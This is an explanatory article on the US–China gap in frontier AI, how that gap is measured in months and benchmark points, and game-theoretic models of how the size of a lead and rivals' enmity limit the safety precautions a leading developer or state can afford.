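# How National Leadership in AI Development Shapes Safety Standards and Capability Concentration

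## What a national lead in AI is and how it is measured

A country leads in artificial intelligence (AI) when its companies and laboratories build more capable AI systems than those of any other country. As of December 2026, the United States leads, China follows some months behind, and no third country is close. JPMorganChase's study *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the rivalry as "fundamentally a two-country race".

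Governments, companies and researchers disagree about the effects of a national lead in AI. Much of the disagreement is over whether a lead makes AI safer and who ends up with the technology. A leading country could use its extra time to test and secure its systems before a rival catches up. It could also use that time to develop AI even faster, or its lead could alarm the rival into cutting corners. Whatever the leading country does about safety, its lead partly determines which governments and firms have the strongest systems and which must buy them, copy them or do without.

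A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company or laboratory that builds such models. Models lose frontier status quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was a frontier model in December 2025. By June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai had published GLM-5.2, a model of similar overall ability, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter it.

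A national lead in AI is the gap between the best AI in the leading country and the best in the next country, measured in months or test scores. The leader is the country or developer ahead, and the follower is the one behind it. A safety standard is a rule or established practice, legal or voluntary, for how developers must test, secure and release AI. One example is making models refuse dangerous questions about biology. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, so a follower can come close in ability while its safeguards remain weaker.

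Capability concentration is the degree to which a few countries or firms hold advanced AI and the means to build it. It is separate from the size of the lead. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) writes that just three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete at the American frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models a little further back.

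### Four kinds of lead

When politicians say their country is ahead in AI, they usually mean it has the best model. By that measure, the United States has a clear lead. In early December 2026, no Chinese system was among the ten highest-scoring models on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from all developers.

A country can also lead in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI. JPMorganChase calls hardware the clearest American advantage but says China has the edge in energy. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that some Chinese developers rely on advanced Nvidia processors in data centres outside China, so they don't have to import the chips. It also reports that a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November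 now requires licences aimed at closing that route.

A national lead can also be measured by domestic adoption, which is how widely a country's own businesses, schools and offices use AI, whatever its quality. Daily use of a cheap, year-old model in a factory adds to this kind of lead, while a brilliant model does not if few people use it. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as centred on rapid adoption of "good enough" models across the domestic economy, but this describes China's effort and does not establish that it is already ahead.

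China's position looks strongest in supplying models to the rest of the world. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models, counts the tokens (fragments of text) that each model handles. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens, more than any other model on the platform, and a Z.ai model came third with about 55 trillion, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The count omits usage bought directly from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, it shows that China leads in at least one large market in the models developers choose to build on, even though it trails in the best model.

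According to JPMorganChase, the US government is betting on a lead in frontier capability, while the Chinese government is betting on adoption, scale and becoming the supplier that other countries depend on. The lead in models matters most for safety, because it determines how much time the leader has before somebody else can build the same thing. The concentration of AI capability depends at least as much on compute and supply as on the lead in models.

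### Two ways to measure a lead in models

Testers measure the distance between two countries' best models in scores or in months.

The score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same tasks. Most published gaps are calculated from an index, which is a weighted average of several tests. The current Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to four areas: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

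Testers measure a gap in months by finding when the leader had a model as good as the follower's best and counting the time between the two. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched a model from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates the gap for every day. It counts how long ago the leading American model last scored at or below the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, the time Chinese developers needed to overtake GPT-4.

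CAISI adds a statistical step, which it borrows from the marking of school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. Because the method accounts for how hard each model's tasks were, it can place models that took different sets of tests on one scale. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026) put that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 times in 100. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

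A lead measured in months and the same lead measured in points can move in opposite directions, partly because the leader's pace can change. A six-month lag equals six points if the best American model gains one point a month, and 18 if it gains three. In *On Kimi K3*, a review of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was six months behind and added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the top American score on its index rose by 21 points in 25 months, less than a point a month. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points, or two points for each month. This comparison is rough, and the gap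 between open and closed models is not quite the gap between China and America, though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But it suggests that a month of lag now means about twice as large a gap in ability as it used to.

The gap in scores also depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a tester gives an American and a Chinese model 100 tasks, 90 easy and 10 hard. Both models solve every easy task, but the American model solves six of the hard ones and the Chinese model three, so they score 96 and 93. The tester decides the test has become too easy and replaces 40 easy tasks with hard ones of the same kind. If each model solves the same share of hard tasks as before, the American model scores 50 + 30 = 80 and the Chinese model 50 + 15 = 65. The gap has grown from 3 points to 15, though neither model has changed. The lag in months may not have changed either. If an American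 model from six months earlier also solved every easy task and three in ten of the hard ones, it ties with the Chinese model on both tests, and the lag is six months on both.

The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the test. In July CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the same set of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1. Someone could therefore cite the same results as evidence of a gap of about 1.5 points or of 38. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the test was saturated, meaning that the top models all score too close to the maximum for it to separate them.

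A lead measured in months still depends on who picks the tests. CAISI noted that V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set. Developers have an incentive to publish their good results, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that nobody outside could have trained on, so its figure is the better of the two. However, CAISI is part of the American government, and The Decoder, a technology news site, suspected it of a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index at the time showed it roughly constant.

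The lag also differs from skill to skill. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber skills (finding and exploiting software flaws). A month later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, though stronger than GLM-5.2 on most general tests, still performed well below the newest American systems on preliminary cyber tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

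### The swings of 2026

Three series of score gaps shaped public discussion during the year. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey, reported in April that the gap had "effectively closed", and Caixin Global (2026) ran the finding under the heading of near parity. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, published a running percentage, which spread through stories such as The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The third series comes from Artificial Analysis, which rebuilt its index on 27 October. The December figure comes from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), a column by a Chinese AI entrepreneur (祁, 2026). The table lists these alongside CAISI's two estimates, which are in months.

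| 2026 | Measured by | Gap between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford, in China Daily | 2.7% |
| April | CAISI | about 8 months |
| May | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Next Web | 9% |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Next Web | 6% |
| June | CAISI | about 6 months |
| September | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | about 3% |
| October, old tests | Artificial Analysis | 3 points |
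| 27 October, new tests | Artificial Analysis | 12 points (58 against 46) |
| Early December | Artificial Analysis, in 祁 | 18 points (65 against 47) |

Figures from different rows are rarely comparable. Stanford's 2.7% is for March, while Bloomberg Intelligence's 10 to 15% is an average for the twelve months before June, and both can be right for the tests they used. It is fairer to follow a single series. Bloomberg's fell from 9% to 6% to 3% in about four months, as Z.ai, Moonshot and then DeepSeek released new models. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported the 3%, but the figure comes from Bloomberg's analysts.

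The jump from 3 to 12 points in late October, which seemed to reverse the trend, needs to be read with care because the tests had changed, as in the invented exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three tests, added harder ones in coding and scientific research, and for the first time put most of the weight (60%) on tests with private questions or hidden answers. The same Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had ranked fourth in the world on the old tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 57 on the version of the index in use when it was released in July, but 44 on the version two revisions later, according to Artificial Analysis' comparison page *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*.

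The gap's growth from 12 points to 18 had a different cause, a higher-scoring American model. The tests hardly changed between late October and early December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score moved by one point, but the top American score rose from 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) to 65 (Claude Fable 5.2). Of the 15 points by which the gap grew in total, nine came with the new tests and six with new models.

The nine may be more than an artefact. 祁 argues that the new tests are fairer because what matters in a model today is whether it can finish long and difficult work by itself, and that the older benchmarks may have hidden an existing weakness. This argument has considerable merit. Private questions are harder to train for, and in the coding test that now carries the most weight, software maintainers judge whether they would accept a model's changes into a real project. But the new tests do not all favour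 the American models. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% on that same coding test, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. The order was very different on the full index, where DeepSeek's model scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and 14 behind Kimi.

At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach up to nine months. This is a forecast and an upper limit, so it deserves less weight than a measurement. Nine months is one month more than CAISI found in the spring and well within the range that Epoch AI recorded up to 2025. It would return the lag to roughly where it was before the Chinese gains of the summer.

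Such forecasts reflect the tighter rules on chips and American developers' efforts to stop distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it copies part of the stronger model's ability. People familiar with the companies told Reuters, in a story printed by The Business Times, that Z.ai had missed its November date for its next flagship model, and that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A developer's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows daily until the next release. Six extra months of waiting could therefore lengthen Moonshot's lag by as much as six months just before its next release. The wait would lengthen China's lag by less, because another Chinese developer may release a better model in the meantime.

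### The gap that governments and firms believe in

Nobody knows the true size of the gap between countries in AI. JPMorganChase points out that governments and companies have little reason to reveal their progress or difficulties. The usual comparisons cover only models that developers have let others test. Decisions about safety rules, chip sales and release dates therefore depend on how large people believe the gap is.

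Beliefs about the size of the US lead have been wrong in both directions. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts thought the United States was three years ahead or more when it introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022. China's lag, as measured by Epoch AI, has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. Investors revised their view abruptly in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model showed how close China had come. By Gul's account, the release wiped a trillion dollars off American technology shares.

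In July 2026 opinion swung too far the other way. CAISI published its estimate of about six months on 8 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within the week Chow reported from Washington that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". The best Chinese and American models were only a few points apart on the popular indices, but people who believed these reports may have been wrong to treat a small difference in score as a short lead in time.

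The belief affected policy immediately. Axios described a dilemma for the administration, in which tougher safety rules might slow American laboratories just as China sped up, while looser ones raised the risk that a developer would release something dangerous. Anthropic responded to the same worry by calling for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up fast through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic sells the models those rivals were copying, so it had a commercial interest in tighter controls as well as a view about security.

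Even a perfectly measured lag describes the gap only while every developer works at full speed, so it cannot show a government what would happen if it slowed its developers down for safety. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this point and divides Chinese capability into what is domestic (chips, talent and data) and what comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A follower that relied largely on the leader's models would slow down when the leader did, and a six-month lead might last for years. A follower that could progress on its own would close the same gap in about six months, or sooner if it was already progressing faster than the leader.

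## How the size of a lead limits the safety a leader can afford

A developer that holds back a finished model for two more months of testing gives up two months of its lead. It faces a similar choice when it divides researchers, chips and time between making a system stronger and making it safer. Researchers who study technology races call this the safety-performance tradeoff. If precautions take time, a leader can use its lead to take them, but only up to the point where a follower would overtake it.

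In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out where that point lies. Their eight-page paper simplifies drastically, but researchers still use it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) lists it among the models of AI competition it builds on.

### The model

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 1.5 that chooses s = 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 that chooses s = 0.4 and scores 0.8, and everyone then faces a 60% chance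 of disaster.

In the model, complete precautions always lower a team's score by one point, so a lead is measured relative to the delay that complete precautions would cause. Nobody knows the real delay, but if it were ten months, a two-month lead would count as 0.2, and the six months that CAISI estimated for GLM-5.2 would count as 0.6. The maximum μ is on the same scale. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on precautions gains them little, but when it is close to zero, skimping decides the race and every team ends up taking no precautions.

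A team that builds a successful AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everybody 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how bad the rival's victory is for the team. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured from the team's own success, so it depends on fear of disaster as well as hostility. A government that detests its rival but thinks a disaster would be five times worse than defeat has an enmity of only 0.2. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, rebuild the model for two states and present a disaster that outweighs the value of winning as a departure from the original. However, rescaling their payoffs gives the original ones. If victory is worth 1,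 a safe defeat 1 − W and a disaster −C, then enmity is e = W/(1 + C). A greater fear of disaster is therefore equivalent to lower enmity in the 2013 model.

### Safety equals lead divided by enmity

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses s, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ to draw level, and very slightly further to win. Its AI would then succeed with probability s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the second team gets s(1 − e). The second team is indifferent when

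s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader can afford this much safety and no more, up to full safety at s = 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the leader cannot sustain a safety level of s = 0.7. The second team can win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth about 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The second team therefore cuts its precautions, the leader has to do the same, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.5. At that level, the second team would have to drop to 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting further. The leader has no reason to go lower either, since it already wins and would only add to its own risk. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice.

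With the same lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only s = 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can maintain complete safety, and a larger lead makes it no safer. Teams with exactly equal capabilities take no precautions if there is any enmity above zero.

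Two developers' precautions appear to depend on their rivals. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's revised safety framework, in which the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) lists this change among the effects of competition. Both cases fit the general idea of the model, but they do not test its formula, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival lacks similar safeguards, regardless of how far ahead or behind that rival is.

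### What the teams know about each other

The formula applies when every team knows every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. The last case can arise because a laboratory can know exactly how many researchers and chips it has without knowing how hard the problem is. The paper describes AI research in 2013 this way.

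The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 1/3 (0.33) | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 5/12 (0.42) | 0.67 |

When no team has any information, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, s = 1, so both take full precautions.

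A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. For two teams and e = 1, this is x/2. A weak team with capability 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, hoping that its rival is even weaker, while a strong team with capability 1.8 chooses 0.9. The stronger team always wins, but it can still be weak, and averaged over all possible winners, one race in three ends in disaster.

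When all capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends on how close the two teams are. In a quarter of races, the lead is 1 or more and the leader can take full safety precautions and still win. In about a fifth, the lead is under 0.2 and disaster is more than 80% likely. Across all races, the average risk is 5/12. Armstrong and colleagues call the teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities an information hazard, meaning true knowledge that does harm.

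Public knowledge of capabilities is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of only 0.4, the chance of disaster is 73% when capabilities are public and 82% when each team knows only its own. Both figures are very high because a team gains a great deal by skimping on safety when μ is this low.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With n teams, the average distance between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so if μ = 2, it falls from 0.67 for two teams to 0.33 for five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms.

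In the 2013 model, adding teams lowers the chance of disaster only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) set at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. With μ at 2, the same change raises it from 19% to 44%.

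### When the stronger side can lose

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, even by a hair. This is why equal teams abandon all precautions, since the smallest cut would decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the payoffs and the score but add luck. They have two states race, and a state with score kᵢ beats a rival with score kⱼ with probability

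1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

CAISI uses the same curve to compare models. The number m measures the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a better score brings victory. A state that is still ahead by 0.2 after its precautions wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting the result and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

Luck makes precautions less of a disadvantage, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. For two equally capable states that know each other's capabilities, the equations give a safety level of s = 2/(me), capped at full safety. At e = 1, safety is 0.4 for m = 5 and 0.2 for m = 10, compared with zero without luck.

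Luck also weakens the connection between lead and safety. Solving the equations for a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 and m = 5 gives safety levels of about 0.48 for the leader and 0.34 for the follower, which now has some chance of winning. Weighted by each side's chance of winning, the probability of avoiding disaster is 42%, only two percentage points more than for equal states. Without luck, the same lead raises that probability from zero to 20%. A modest lead therefore improves safety most in highly decisive races, which are also more dangerous.

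Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when each state knows only its own capability, or knows no state's capability, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a race without luck is riskier than one decided by luck alone. In their simulations with public capabilities, risk rises sharply with decisiveness (m), then falls slightly once m exceeds about 20.

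The effect of revealing capabilities also depends on decisiveness. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, because the follower sees little chance of catching up, but if they learn they are close, both cut their precautions steeply. The danger from close races dominates when decisiveness and enmity are high, which makes secrecy safer, while openness is safer in less decisive races. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, secrecy becomes safer than openness once decisiveness rises above about m = 6, the level at which a net lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own.

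The paper uses several historical races as examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy, which Emery-Xu and colleagues blame for the rush, explains only part of it, since the American arsenal grew from 40 to more than 1,000 by 1965, after the United States had discovered its mistake. Sputnik is a better example of the danger of public knowledge between close rivals. Everyone could see the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite four months later.

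Decisiveness can change during a race, as it did during work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more certain that money and effort would produce a weapon, and the programme became larger, more secret and less cautious.

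The paper associates high decisiveness with technologies that are iterations of existing ones, and frontier models largely fit that description. Developers also publish test scores within days of a release, but reveal much less about unreleased models. If today's race is both decisive and fairly public, and if enmity is high, it belongs to the type that Emery-Xu and colleagues find most dangerous. In such a race, the July 2026 headlines about an erased lead could have done harm even if they were wrong, because a government that believed them had a reason to accept less safety.

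### Countries in place of teams

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about development teams, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues write about states and assume that a state's capability is determined by factors such as national income and military spending. Treating a country as a development team requires several assumptions, some of which fit AI poorly.

In the formula, Δ is the lead over the next team, whichever country that team is in. A national lead of six months counts as Δ only if all the developers in the leading country act together. Otherwise the relevant rival may be another company in the same country that is much closer behind. Roussel and colleagues list treating states as single actors among the limits of their model, and mention elections as one reason a government may not act in its country's long-term interest.

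Governments also can't choose an exact level of safety. Roussel and colleagues give each state just two options, pausing for maximum safety or racing with a 15% risk of disaster, so safety changes in jumps. A lead can then make the leader pause while the follower keeps racing. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the race has little uncertainty, and a defeated state gains nothing from its rival's success. By their formulas, the leader will pause even while its rival races once it thinks a disaster would be about 1.4 times as bad as victory would be good. The follower won't do the same until it thinks a disaster would be about 16 times as bad as victory would be good.

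In the 2013 model each team sets its safety level once, but real developers choose again with every release, after seeing what others did. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race game in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half but raised their risk of a setback at the end. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, as the formula predicts.

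The evidence for that second result is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses, and it did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave when a disaster affects everyone. Models with repeated choices and a changing gap, such as those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, address the timing problem directly.

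The assumption of a single winner is harder to defend. In the 2013 model, the loser's recklessness harms nobody because only the winner's AI runs. In practice, a follower releases its systems too, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, which had weaker safeguards. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this possibility by letting the loser's precautions count for part of the total. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions set it back in the race as much as before but determine only part of the overall risk. States choose half as much safety as in the single-winner version when enmity is 1, nobody knows any capabilities and both sides' precautions count equally, unless full safety was feasible anyway. A leader whose lead allowed it complete safety would still be exposed to whatever the follower released.

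The 2013 model also fixes capabilities before the race starts, so nobody can buy, copy or withhold them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption. Competitors in its model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and a government can widen or narrow the gap by making compute cheaper for one of them. A very large subsidy to one competitor brings the probability of avoiding disaster close to 1, because the others can no longer keep up and it can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy often makes disaster more likely. These findings come from computer solutions at many chosen parameter values, not from a general proof, but they suggest that even if a huge lead is safe, a modest increase in a lead may not improve safety.

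### When safety also improves performance

All the results so far assume that precautions slow a developer down, but some help it instead. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. Likewise, a model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell.

To see what depends on this assumption, suppose that full precautions in the 2013 model lower a team's score by p points instead of one. The second team must then cut its safety by Δ/p to catch up, and the same steps as before give s = Δ/(pe), so halving p doubles the level of safety that a given lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives s = 0.2 when p = 1, s = 0.4 when p = 0.5 and full safety when p = 0.2. If p is zero or negative, even a team that cares only about winning loses nothing by taking full precautions, and safety no longer depends on the size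 of the lead, the enmity, the number of teams or what they know about each other.

In a race without luck, a leader can give up only as much performance for safety as its lead allows. Two equal teams have no lead, so reducing the performance they must give up for safety does not help unless it falls to zero. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a more general form of this problem, called risk compensation. When a breakthrough makes any given system safer, companies use the margin to build riskier and more powerful systems, and competition can wipe out the whole benefit. The article adds that a breakthrough does reduce risk when companies already operate at the limit of the performance they can achieve, because they cannot turn it into speed.

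Recent research has found that training language models to be safer can reduce their capabilities, but not always by much. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines a "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies that found such a tradeoff and lists methods for reducing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data meant to improve a model's behaviour had only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. These studies measure lost ability in a finished model, but not the months a developer spends on testing or on holding back a release, which are most directly comparable with a national lead.

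Developers have good reason to take precautions that benefit them overall, whatever their rivals do. The race affects precautions that slow a developer down or make its AI less capable without giving it any advantage. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the general conclusions of the 2013 model still hold for these precautions, so a longer lead and lower enmity allow more safety.

If either side can cause a disaster, the benefit of a longer lead is less certain. Jensen and colleagues use θ for the degree to which higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. When θ is high, helping the stronger competitor is better for safety than helping the weaker one, as the 2013 model would suggest. When θ is low, both sides are willing to invest in safety, but widening the gap pushes the weaker side to cut corners, so helping the weaker competitor is better. A large enough lead still brings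 safety in both cases, provided that the leader gains nothing from improving performance further once its rivals cannot compete. The formula s = Δ/e, in which every extra month of lead adds a little safety, no longer holds.

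## How leader and follower behave as the gap changes

The formula s = Δ/e describes a race in which each side chooses its precautions once and the gap never changes. In a real race the follower may catch up, and both sides know it. The follower has to decide whether to use the AI it has or wait until it understands the technology better, and the leader has to guess which the follower will choose.

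Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled these decisions in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Two states compete to be first to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and after every period a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Both states see both levels, then choose simultaneously whether to wait or deploy.

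The versions a state can deploy depend on its level. At level 1, it can build only a weaker version, which it doesn't yet understand well. At level 2, it can choose between the strongest version it knows how to build and a weaker one that it understands better and can run more safely. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and wins without any risk.

An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster or fail, in which case the race goes on. If both states deploy, the stronger version goes first. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1. Because e lies between 0 and 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

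### Why a follower gambles

A one-step simplification, which is not in the paper, shows what tempts the follower. Suppose that the follower is certain to lose if it waits, so that waiting is worth −e. If it deploys, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is then worth −d − (1 − w − d)e, which is better than −e when

w × e > d × (1 − e).

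The left side is the chance of winning, w, times how bad the defeat it avoids would be. The right side is the chance of disaster, d, times how much worse a disaster is than a defeat. If w = 0.33 and d = 0.17, a follower with an enmity of 0.3 waits, because 0.099 is less than 0.119. With the same technology and the same dangers, a follower with an enmity of 0.6 deploys, because 0.198 is greater than 0.068. The switch from waiting to deploying happens at an enmity of 0.34.

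The full model adds a chance that the follower catches up if it waits, which makes gambling less attractive. But waiting also exposes the follower to a disaster that the leader might cause. This gives the follower a reason to gamble, because winning first would prevent the leader's attempt.

### When a close race is safer than a gap

In the 2013 model, a close race is always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a different result because a state that catches up gains a safer way to compete. At level 1, the follower can compete only by taking the risk of deploying a version it barely understands. At level 2, it can deploy equally powerful technology at much lower risk, or keep waiting, hoping to reach level 3 first.

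Whether a gap or a tie is safer depends on the enmity between leader and follower and on how likely the follower's technology is to work. If enmity is moderate, or the technology would almost never work, the follower waits until it has caught up before deploying, so a gap is safer. If enmity is high and the technology has a reasonable chance of working, the follower deploys it immediately, and the danger falls once the follower catches up.

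In one set of values from the paper, deploying the strongest version a state can build carries an 11% risk of disaster, deploying one level lower carries a 1% risk, and a state gains a level in only 1% of periods. If we also assume that the level-1 version either wins or causes a disaster in 14% of attempts, each attempt by the follower has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, the follower deploys anyway, and under the model's rules the race ends in disaster about 41% of the time. If the follower had already caught up, both states would deploy the safer version and the chance of disaster would be about 7%. At an enmity of 0.4, the follower waits, and the chance of disaster is about 7% whether or not it has caught up.

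When learning is faster and enmity is lower, the race can become more dangerous if the follower catches up. Suppose enmity is 0.3, a state gains a level in a quarter of periods, and its strongest version carries a 25% risk. While one state is ahead, neither deploys, because the leader has a good chance of mastering the technology before anyone takes a risk. From this position, the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time, compared with about 9% from a tie, where both states deploy the safer version.

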